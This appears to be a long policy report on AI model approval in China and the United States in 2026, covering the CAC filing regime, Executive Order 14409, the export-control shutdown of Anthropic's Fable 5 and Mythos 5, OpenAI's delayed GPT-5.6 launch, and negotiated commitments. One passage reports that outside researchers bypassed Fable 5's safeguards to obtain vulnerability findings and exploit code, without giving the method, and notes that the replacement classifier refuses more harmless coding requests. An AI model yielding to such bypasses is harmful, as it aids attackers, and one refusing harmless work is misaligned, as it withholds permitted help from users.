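In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang first describes the system as a licensing regime. She reads Article 17 as requiring the assessment and the filing before launch, and calls China the first and only country to have "mandated a licensing requirement" for such services. Later in the paper, she reports that this requirement became less stringent from late 2023, when many companies no longer needed a licence and only registered with local CAC offices. She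 bases this on interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong in December 2023.

Zhang argues more broadly that China has regulated AI leniently. On 31 August 2023, two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, eleven companies, including Baidu, SenseTime and Baichuan, received permission to launch, and by January 2024 more than 40 models and applications had been approved. She attributes the leniency to the state's own interests. The government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. By 2023 it also faced a weak economy and American restrictions on chips. Ministries that promote industry had helped to soften the Interim Measures, and in her view Chinese officials and courts took the softer text as a signal to treat the companies leniently.

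The speed of the first approvals is weaker evidence of leniency than it looks, because the draft had been public since April and the first eleven companies may have been talking to regulators for months before August. Zhang also notes that the authorities had Apple remove about a hundred generative AI apps from its Chinese app store shortly before the rules took effect. A lenient regime can approve favoured companies' products quickly while keeping many others off the market.

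Sheehan bases his reading on how the registry changed. Under the 2022 rules it was a tool for collecting information, though the CAC's user manual already asked for more than the rules listed, such as the datasets behind an algorithm and whether they contained biometric data. The Interim Measures did not explicitly change the process, but in 2023, he writes, regulators began to treat it "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process" by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. He names no company whose filing they held back. His strongest evidence is the draft standard, which sets a pass mark that a system only for keeping records would not need.

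The two scholars therefore agree that in 2023 the CAC decided which public models could launch. They differ mainly in emphasis. Sheehan describes a power that officials acquired, while Zhang argues that the way they used it did little harm to major companies. Both can be right, because requiring approval before launch is still licensing even if nearly every applicant is approved.

### Date, province or product

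In the spring of 2024 lawyers were describing repeated rounds of testing, which is still hard to reconcile with the claim that from late 2023 many companies only had to register.

The difference in dates explains at most part of the disagreement. Sheehan was writing about the months after July 2023 and Zhang about a change at the end of that year, so a general relaxation could have made Sheehan's account out of date by the time it appeared. But Bit Wise, whose interviews came later than Zhang's, found a demanding procedure still in operation. Dates could explain the whole disagreement only if the CAC had relaxed the rules in December and tightened them again by April, and nobody reports that.

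Differences between provinces are a more plausible explanation. Companies apply through the CAC office where they are registered, and lawyers disagreed about what those offices did. If an office only passed on documents, it would have looked like a registrar to the companies it dealt with, even if central regulators tested the model afterwards. Neither set of interviews identifies the provinces, so this cannot be checked. Beijing's municipal office matters more than most because the city has about 30% of the country's filed models, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

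The type of product is probably the main reason the two accounts differ. China now has a lighter procedure for applications that use somebody else's filed model, which companies complete with local CAC offices. This is very close to what Zhang's interviewees described. If they were thinking of such applications and Bit Wise's lawyers were thinking of new models, both groups could have been accurate. This is an inference, because Zhang does not say which products her interviewees had in mind, but it fits the later record. According to the totals in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 105 of the 435 applications on the lighter list at the end of 2025 had registered before that year began, so the procedure was already in use in 2024, within months of the interviews.

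For a frontier developer, the distinction between products matters more than the date, because a company that trains its own models would have faced the harder filing throughout.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 the CAC was struggling with the number of filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was considering sorting models by risk and thoroughly testing only the riskier ones. That August its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize" the filing process and reduce companies' compliance costs.

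By 2026 officials were sorting products mainly by who controls the model. Sabio's August 2026 guide *What is China's AIGC Filing?* describes the current division. It was written for AppInChina, which helps foreign businesses with these procedures. The right-hand column below compares each route with the arrangements defined at the start of this report.

| Product | Usual route in 2026 | Closest arrangement |
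|---|---|---|
| A company's own model, offered to the public | Full filing, with possible live tests | Licensing |
| An open-source model that the company runs itself | Full filing | Licensing |
| A model whose weights the company has fine-tuned | Full filing | Licensing |
| An app that calls a filed Chinese model | Registration | Filing, with some review |
| An app that calls an unfiled foreign model | Generally no access to registration | Close to a ban, unless the model completes a full filing |
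| A system for employees only | Generally none | No duty to file |

The Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) confirms that the CAC reports filing and registration as separate procedures and still cites the Interim Measures as the basis for both, although Article 17 mentions only one. By changing their practice, officials have thus made the system lighter for one group of companies, just as they made it heavier in 2023.

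The division between filing and registration does not follow risk very closely. A small company that fine-tunes an open-source model for recipes may need a full filing, while an app with millions of users may only need to register because it calls a model that someone else has filed. The CAC has already tested the model behind the app, which partly justifies the lighter treatment. But adding new tools and data to a filed model can create risks that were absent when officials tested it. According to Sabio, local offices look at the architecture in some of these cases, and registration is not automatic.

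The tests have also become more formal. The current baseline for a full filing is a 2025 national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which has almost the same title as the February 2024 requirements. According to Sabio's summary, the standard includes the familiar keyword lists and questions that a model must refuse or must answer. It also includes checks for backdoors and other vulnerabilities, separation of the systems for training and running a model, and incident response plans. These are closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than political keywords are, but they don't test for dangerous capabilities. Providers must reassess a model after a material update, so a developer that releases several versions a year may go through parts of the process repeatedly.

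Providers now have other duties besides filing. Since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that AI companion services now need a security assessment once they reach thresholds such as one million registered users. In July 2026 seven generative AI services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence, completed filing, so the system also covers foreign companies and on-device models.

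Accounts differ on whether filings are now handled faster. At a press conference in February 2026, Beijing officials said that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months and that the city had completed 216 filings (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

Sabio says there is no guaranteed processing time anywhere in China and that a full filing can take several months, often because the product in the test account does not match the documents. Beijing and AppInChina both have an interest in how long filing is said to take, because Beijing is competing with other cities for AI companies and AppInChina sells help with a process it describes as difficult.

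Under Article 24, a company whose chatbot is ready on 1 March could launch that day and file by the middle of the month. If it instead applies on 1 March and waits the Beijing average, the faster figure, it launches around 1 May. Some companies can shorten the wait by filing during development, but only if the version officials test is close to the one they intend to release.

### Launching without an accepted filing

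In early 2024, the evidence was mixed on what happened to companies that launched without acceptance. Apps had disappeared from Apple's store, but Zhang found no case in which the authorities had used the new AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company responsible for an infringement.

Enforcement has since become more visible. In 2026 the CAC made missing filings and registrations one of the targets of a national campaign against misuse of AI. By July it had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. That total covers every kind of violation in the campaign, including poor labelling and unsafe training data, so it can't be used to work out how many products were taken offline for a missing filing. Possible sanctions range from meetings with regulators and correction orders to removal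 of the app or website.

App stores help enforce the filing requirement. Chambers reports that they must verify compliance before listing a service, so a company without an accepted filing may be stopped before the CAC needs to punish it. This is a stronger barrier than an occasional fine. In the penalty model, the chance of detection is close to one for any product that depends on a store.

According to Chambers, the CAC may take down unfiled services in its sweeps, particularly those that have many users or generate illegal content. An obscure chatbot on its own website could presumably run for some time without a filing, so for its owner the rule would be less strict in practice than on paper. A frontier developer can't go unnoticed in this way, because its models attract users and attention immediately. If it wants to release its own model to the Chinese public, the filing duty is effectively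 a licensing requirement.

Legislators could still change the text to match this practice. According to Asia Society, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state-affiliated institute, published a model AI law in 2023 that would require an explicit licence for high-risk applications on a "negative list". In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, called for faster work on a national AI law. Until one passes, developers can best learn what they must do before a release from the provincial CAC office, which can change its requirements without an amendment to Article 17.

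## The United States: voluntary review and government-imposed delay

China has a binding filing duty, which officials treat as a licensing requirement for companies that release their own models. In the summer of 2026, the United States had no federal licensing rule for models, only an executive order that invited developers to show their models to the government first. Within four weeks of the signing, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third.

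### What the June 2 order contains

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, eleven days after Politico published a leaked draft. The White House had planned to sign it in late May and had already invited AI executives when it abruptly postponed the signing, according to Tech Policy Press. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the wording barely changed between the leaked draft and the signed order. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two differences. The draft let the government have a model for up to 90 days before the developer's other partners received it, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the drafters of the scheme must consult.

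In section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, Trump gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to create, by the same date, a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, let the government examine it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

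The examination can begin up to 30 days before a company plans to release a model to "other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no length for the period between the two releases. It also sets no score that a model must reach, no deadline for officials to finish and no penalty for companies that don't take part. The threshold covers only cyber capability, so a model that was exceptional at biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

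Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nobody may read section 3 as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because section 5 leaves intact any authority Congress has already given to agencies, including under export control law. Section 5 also denies companies any right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue based on the disclaimer alone.

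Trump had little legal authority to go further. Just Security argued that mandatory licensing would have required either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose it without one. A Lawfare interview with Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, also covered the lack of clear authority for mandatory vetting. But courts can protect a developer only if it brings a case, so they will not review a delay that the developer accepts.

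### Anthropic and the export control directive

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. It made Fable 5 available to the public with heavy safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block apparent hacking attempts. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. These details come from Anthropic, an interested party, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but independent reports confirm the main dates of the shutdown.

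On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, told Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. The bureau reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

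The government disclosed no specific threat, and most of what outsiders know about its reasons comes from the company and one anonymous official. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The directive came after the government learned of their report. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the controls were "a last resort" after officials had spent hours begging the company to cooperate. Anthropic's chronology mentions no such conversation before the directive.

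Anthropic maintains that the bypass was minor. In its own tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit. If so, the shutdown withheld nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic chose the tests and had an obvious interest in the result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made much the same argument in an open letter. Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, said in an interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs but was not unbeatable. He also thought that Anthropic had partly brought the trouble on itself by advertising Mythos as far beyond everything else.

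Officials still had a reasonable case for acting on June 12. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so the public's protection depended on those safeguards. Someone had just bypassed part of them, and officials could not know that evening how much the method could bypass. Anthropic spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and others before publishing its answer.

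That reasoning supports a pause while people run tests. It doesn't explain why the directive singled out foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass. The government probably singled them out because export control was the power it had available. The Atlantic Council points out that such controls normally target defined uses, such as building a weapon, and are poorly suited to cutting off a whole class of users from a live service.

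Some critics suspect a political motive, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and was fighting the company in court. That is plausible, but the Amazon report gave officials an ordinary security reason for the controls. They also lifted the controls within three weeks, which they would have been less likely to do if they had wanted to punish the company.

The government began restoring access on June 26, when it approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. The company says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also recorded several promises by Anthropic about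 security and future models.

Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US organisations after the controls ended. On June 30 Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to restore access for the wider group of Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. These partners were now excluded under a privately negotiated agreement between Anthropic and the government rather than a legal order.

### OpenAI and the request

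OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 before the launch. At the government's request, OpenAI released the model on June 26 to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model publicly the next day.

A June 26 post by Sam Altman is the best public evidence of what OpenAI would otherwise have done. He called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that it came "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reproduces the passage. If Altman's account is right, the government accounts for more or less all of the 13 days. He wrote the post after the request, when he needed to placate disappointed customers, so it is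 weaker evidence than a dated launch plan would be. The post is consistent with the earlier report that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, since a company can plan an open launch and still prepare for officials to object.

The government's reasons are even harder to establish than in Anthropic's case, where a reported bypass was known. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) describes a process that ran that summer with no published criteria, defined timelines or legal basis, and that relied on pressure. OpenAI went along with it but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

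All of the delay that the request caused counts as part of the gap between written and actual strictness. The Commerce Department, by contrast, used a power over Anthropic that export control law already gave it, though few people would have predicted its use against a chatbot.

### Did the order make the request hard to refuse?

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, treats the directive as an implicit threat to every later release and is certain that OpenAI took note of it. *License To Model*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, likewise describes the voluntary framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Both infer this from the sequence of events.

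The anonymous official's remark to Politico is probably better evidence than the timing because it comes from the government's side. If officials spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate and issued the directive only when that failed, they had shown two weeks before OpenAI's preview that a legal order could follow a failed request. The official was defending the decision and had reason to make Anthropic look stubborn, but the account also makes the request to OpenAI look less voluntary, which the official is unlikely to have intended.

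How likely would a shutdown have to be before agreeing became the cheaper choice? Let *t* be the chance that a refusal leads to a shutdown as long as Anthropic's, and suppose that OpenAI cares only about lost days:

- expected cost of refusing = *t* × 19 days
- cost of agreeing = 13 days

Refusing is worse if *t* is above about 68%, which is a high threshold. But some customers could use GPT-5.6 during the preview, so a day of limited release probably hurt OpenAI less than a day of shutdown would have. If it did half as much harm, the threshold falls to about 34%. OpenAI also had to decide without knowing either number. Fable 5 was still offline on June 26, and a shutdown may have looked likely to last much longer than 19 days.

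Before June 12, a developer could reasonably have set *t* close to zero, because the government had never done such a thing. The directive must have raised *t*, though nobody outside OpenAI knows to what level.

OpenAI also had reasons to agree that were unrelated to export controls. It had a contract to provide AI on the Defense Department's classified systems. Officials were still writing the framework, and a cooperative company could hope to influence it. A limited launch to selected partners was close to what the June 2 order had invited developers to do. The directive very likely made refusal harder, but OpenAI might have agreed without it.

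### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August, roughly on time, and declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to the administration for details. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already requested information about the framework. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced on September 2 that the group had gone to court to enforce its request. The text was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments.

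An unpublished framework adds nothing to written strictness, however detailed it is. Outsiders can't tell whether officials are applying the same clear thresholds to every developer or deciding each case on a whim, because either way they see only a delayed release. Developers that have seen the thresholds can plan launches around them, but a start-up that hasn't may not learn that its model is covered until an official calls.

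De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, since governments have long reviewed technologies that have both civilian and military uses. She objects to how the reviews are done, and would expect published thresholds, time limits, outcomes that outsiders can understand and someone who answers for the decision. Without these, she argues, decisions depend on relationships and often on politics. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance levels that triggered export controls, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI by publishing the capabilities that trigger a review.

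The analogy is useful but imperfect, because anyone can read a key length off a specification, whereas a model's measured skill at hacking depends on which tests people run and how hard they try to draw the skill out. A published threshold might also tempt developers to train models to score just below it. Officials could still publish a description of the capabilities that concern them and a deadline for their own answer without helping attackers much.

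### Rival agencies and the decline of CAISI

The government already had a body for testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's standards institute. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI go back to the Biden administration. The June 2 order doesn't name CAISI. The order assigns the main jobs to the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security, and has the director of the NSA decide which models are covered.

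About a week after the signing, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Its sources saw the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security concerns to count for more. Other officials complained that a new group would repeat work CAISI already did. David Sacks, the venture capitalist and White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing would slow deployment, whichever agency ran it. OpenAI pressed the administration to preserve CAISI's power.

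Officials disagreed about whether to test models strictly and who should test them. This makes it risky to treat the government as one actor with one standard. A developer might satisfy CAISI's testers and still face an objection from security officials who had never seen the results.

Something like this may have happened to Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. CAISI also played only a minor part in the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. No one in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to it.

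The silence imposed on CAISI also makes company accounts harder to check. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would be valuable support from a neutral body, but the public has heard it only from Anthropic.

CAISI's position got worse over the summer. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, July 21, 2026). The White House had removed his predecessor, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment in April. By November the body had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and still had no permanent head. It was no longer publishing research, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's (AP, *Staff at the US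 center for AI safety*, November 8).

AP's main finding is that CAISI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although on paper the center is an independent division of the Commerce Department. AP attributes this to two anonymous former officials with knowledge of the conversations, and the White House did not respond to its specific questions about the arrangement. Two anonymous sources are a modest basis for such a claim, and AP doesn't describe the White House changing any of the center's findings. Some critics fear that findings will now be softened to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the center attention and money. The second view could be right, given how little influence the center had when it was further from the White House.

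The remaining role for government testers is also uncertain. In September Trump asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary accord, and Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting private evaluation firms. AP notes that the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them. They couldn't do that to a government body with legal powers, but CAISSI has no such powers.

### The argument that this is licensing

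Several critics have concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models without saying so. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) claimed on June 26 that events had confirmed an earlier warning about "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". On the left, Adam Conner made the case at length for the Center for American Progress in August and returned to it in an October article for Lawfare. He concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime but argues that together they do.

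| Premise | Main support | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Officials set the standard that a model must meet | The classified threshold and the secret framework | The order's threshold decides which models are covered, and says nothing about which may be released |
| Officials decide who gets early access | OpenAI shared its partners' names with the government | OpenAI describes the response as feedback |
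| Officials decide when the public gets a model | GPT-5.6 came out the day after the reported green light | This is a single release |
| Developers cannot safely refuse | The directive against Anthropic | The link to OpenAI's decision is an inference |

The fourth premise matters most because, if it holds, even a polite request can work as a condition of release. The other three alone describe a consultation that a developer could leave at any time. The evidence for the fourth premise is good but circumstantial, as the timing of the two June cases shows.

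Conner also calls the directive a stark contradiction of the order's disclaimer. Read literally, the two are consistent, because the disclaimer limits only section 3 and the Commerce Department relied on export control law. His broader complaint still holds, because a developer who read the disclaimer on June 2 as a promise that no one would block a release would have been badly misled within ten days.

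The GPT-5.6 case nearly meets the definition of licensing, since OpenAI held the model back until the government agreed. The Fable 5 case was closer to a product recall than to licensing, because Anthropic released the model first and the government intervened three days later. Anthropic still had to satisfy officials before relaunching it.

Two cases are not much evidence for deciding whether the United States has a licensing regime. In China, hundreds of models and applications have gone through filing or registration, and app stores turn away products that lack it. The two best-documented American cases both date from June, before officials had finished the framework. It would help to know whether any developer has since released a covered model without review, and what happened next, but this is difficult to find out because the list of covered models is secret. The events of June show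 that the administration is able and willing to stop a frontier release, but they are weaker evidence that every developer now needs its permission.

### The case for acting informally

Speed is the first argument for informal action, but legislators can also write emergency powers into a statute. Officials moved against Fable 5 three days after its release, when Congress had passed no general law on frontier models. Had they been required to follow a procedure with published criteria, hearings and appeals, they would have struggled to respond within a week. Conner himself would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

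Secrecy has a better justification in this field than in most. If officials published the details of a working bypass, or a list of the attacks a model had mastered, they would help the people they want to stop. If they published the test questions, developers could train their models on them. These are reasons to hide methods and findings, but they apply much less to the rule itself, which determines who has to wait, for how long and on whose decision.

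The third advantage is consent. Developers who cooperate can give testers far more than the testers could get by subpoena, including early versions of a model, computing power and the time of the engineers who built its safeguards. Anthropic offered all of these on June 30, the day the government lifted its controls. Ball and Kevin Frazier, a Lawfare writer, have proposed a voluntary framework of this kind, in which CAISI would "kick the tires" of new models. The value of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consent depends on what they thought would happen if they refused. Assessing this defence therefore requires settling the fourth premise of the licensing argument.

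AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that a formal government vetting regime would slow innovation and could come to protect established companies. It favors letting standards emerge from practice. A small developer might find a licence expensive, but it might find an unwritten system worse, because getting through one depends on knowing the right officials, and large companies usually know them. RANE adds that limiting American models may give Chinese rivals an opening, a risk that applies to formal and informal controls alike.

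In June, Anthropic got a legal order with 90 minutes' notice, while OpenAI got a request. The most common objection is that the government's actions were arbitrary. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls them a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. But the difference in treatment does not prove arbitrariness, because the companies' situations also differed. Fable 5 was already in public use when officials learned of a bypass, whereas GPT-5.6 had not launched, so officials had time to ask.

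The better complaint is that the government hasn't published its criteria, so outsiders can't compare the two cases and judge whether Anthropic's history with the Pentagon played any part. Officials who acted for good reasons can't show that they did. In a hypothetical example from Conner, the administration secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and gives it the newest models early, but leaves out its Democratic counterpart. There is no sign that anyone has done this, but under a secret framework there might be no sign even if someone had.

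### Amodei's call for a defined process

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay with five principles for AI legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his proposals include compulsory risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, and independent safety tests with government authority to block unsafe models. He also suggests that developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports Amodei's idea that a new law could let CAISSI decide when a pause is warranted.

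Amodei's outline would be considerably stricter on paper than anything the government asked for in June. The June 2 order says officials may examine a covered model for up to 30 days if its developer agrees. The outline would give a named body the legal power to stop a model, and its rules would also reach models that a company uses only in-house, where existing American and European rules are weak. Anthropic had taken the same position in June, when its own models were offline.

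Amodei's company, Anthropic, has an interest in the result. It suffered the harshest intervention of the summer and would gain if the next one had to follow published rules. It has also been delaying its own work. Johnson describes a six-week delay to the release of its latest model, while Amodei's post on X refers to a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the long first stage of training, for the next one. Either delay is more than twice as long as the 19-day shutdown, and a law that bound competitors would make such delays less of a competitive disadvantage for Anthropic. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people with less to gain. Conner and the Atlantic Council also want clear statutory powers, though the Council would start with executive measures and have Congress make them durable.

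Others think the outline is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded by promoting a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi notes that Amodei offers his principles as a minimum, but doubts that competent developers and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

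Legislation has become more likely. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders have joined calls for a bill, although the White House may resist one. If Congress adopts Amodei's suggestion and changes nothing else, the power to halt a frontier model will go to a center with $10 million a year, no permanent head and, if AP's sources are right, an informal duty to report to the White House.

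## Commitments negotiated between governments and developers

A *negotiated commitment* is a promise that a developer makes to a government after bargaining, whether or not it is legally binding. Until Congress passes a law on frontier models, the US government must get most of what it wants from developers by agreement. Britain also relies on such promises, since UK AISI can test a model only if its developer agrees.

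The wording of a promise does not reliably show how strictly it binds a developer. A developer can safely ignore a firm promise that nobody can check, but may work hard to keep a vague one if the government can shut down its product. An observer therefore needs to know what each side has that the other wants, what they wrote down, who can check on the developer, and what happens if it breaks its promise.

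### Anthropic's promises of June 30

When the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the department and Anthropic each described what the company had promised. Anthropic published four commitments on its website, covering early access, information sharing, joint research and a common industry standard. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave his own account in a letter to the company. The New York Times saw the letter, and Frenkel and Swanson summarise it in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*. Reuters also saw it, and Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) repeats the main passage.

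| Subject | Lutnick's letter, as reported | Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Not mentioned separately | Early access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers |
| Releases | Work with the government on releases of Mythos, Fable and future models | No promise to wait for approval |
| Security problems | Proactively detect and address risks | Quickly investigate significant jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing safeguards) |
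| Reporting | Inform the government of any malicious activity | Notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse |
| Joint research | None reported | Dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation" |
| Standards | Work on protocols and standards | Work toward a shared, voluntary industry standard |
| Breach | The department may reconsider its decision | None stated |

Lutnick's letter describes a broader reporting duty than Anthropic does, covering *any* malicious activity rather than only *significant* problems. People try to misuse popular chatbots every day, and officials can't want a report on each attempt, so the two sides probably have some unwritten understanding of what must be reported.

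The word "releases" matters more, and it appears in the passage Reuters quoted but not in Frenkel and Swanson's summary, which mentions only protocols and standards for future models. If the quotation is accurate, Anthropic agreed to involve officials in releasing future models. Under Anthropic's own list, officials can test such models before release, but the company doesn't commit to waiting for a favourable result.

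Anthropic's promises look like a mixture of conditions and offers. Lutnick recorded his version of them in the same document that granted the relief, and warned that the department could reconsider if the company broke them. In public he also wrote like a licensing authority, announcing that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). He had determined in a letter four days earlier that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain partners to use Mythos 5 (Geo News, 2026, *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models*).

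Anthropic, however, describes its list as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals. It had worked with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years, so officials did not force the idea of early access on it in June. It would also have been odd for officials to demand research teams and computing power in response to a bypassed safeguard. But each side had an interest in its own version, because Anthropic could present concessions as generosity and Lutnick could show that the controls had achieved something. Without the negotiating drafts, the best guess is that the promises that appear in both versions were conditions and the research resources were an offer.

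Lutnick used the phrase "work diligently" for the promise about standards and releases. Such vague wording would normally weaken a commitment, because a court would struggle to decide when someone had broken it. Here it favours the government, because the department decides whether Anthropic has been diligent and can restore the controls.

Lutnick also reserved the right to reconsider if "circumstances change", so Anthropic could keep every promise and still face new controls. The penalty model described earlier assumed that compliance removes the risk of a penalty. To drop that assumption, let *a* be the chance of another shutdown if the company keeps its promises, *b* the chance if it breaks them, and *L* the cost of the shutdown:

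- the most worth spending on keeping the promises = (*b* − *a*) × *L*

A government that punishes developers unpredictably gives them less reason to keep their promises. At the invented $5 million a day used earlier, another 19-day shutdown would cost a developer $95 million. If breaking its promises raised the risk of a shutdown from 5% to 25%, keeping them would be worth up to $19 million. If officials were so unpredictable that even a developer that kept its promises faced a 20% risk, keeping them would be worth only $4.75 million.

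The promise about future releases may already have had an effect. By late September, Anthropic had announced Mythos 5.1 but made it available only to a set of US organisations. It wrote that it was coordinating with the government to expand access (quoted in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*), and had written almost the same about Mythos 5 on June 30. Unless a new order covered Mythos 5.1, the restriction must have come from the June promise, a fresh request or Anthropic's own caution. Caution is quite possible, since Anthropic chose to limit access to the original Mythos in April.

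### The White House accord of September 29

On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Unlike the June letter, it is a public pledge with the same wording for all six companies.

The accord describes four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes. Each company should monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator should check it independently. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

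The verbs are weaker than this structure suggests. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. A former reviewer for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) criticizes this wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. CFIUS negotiates security conditions with companies involved in foreign investments, and the reviewer argues that any government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can prove such a statement false. A company could sincerely believe that it should have an external auditor and never hire one. The reviewer finds "will" only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly about standards.

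This reading is slightly too harsh. The signatories also wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which concerns their own conduct, not just their beliefs. A company that still had no auditor after a year would have trouble reconciling that with this sentence, although the signatories apparently set no deadline. Republic World, by contrast, overstates the commitment when it writes that the accord "mandates" the four layers.

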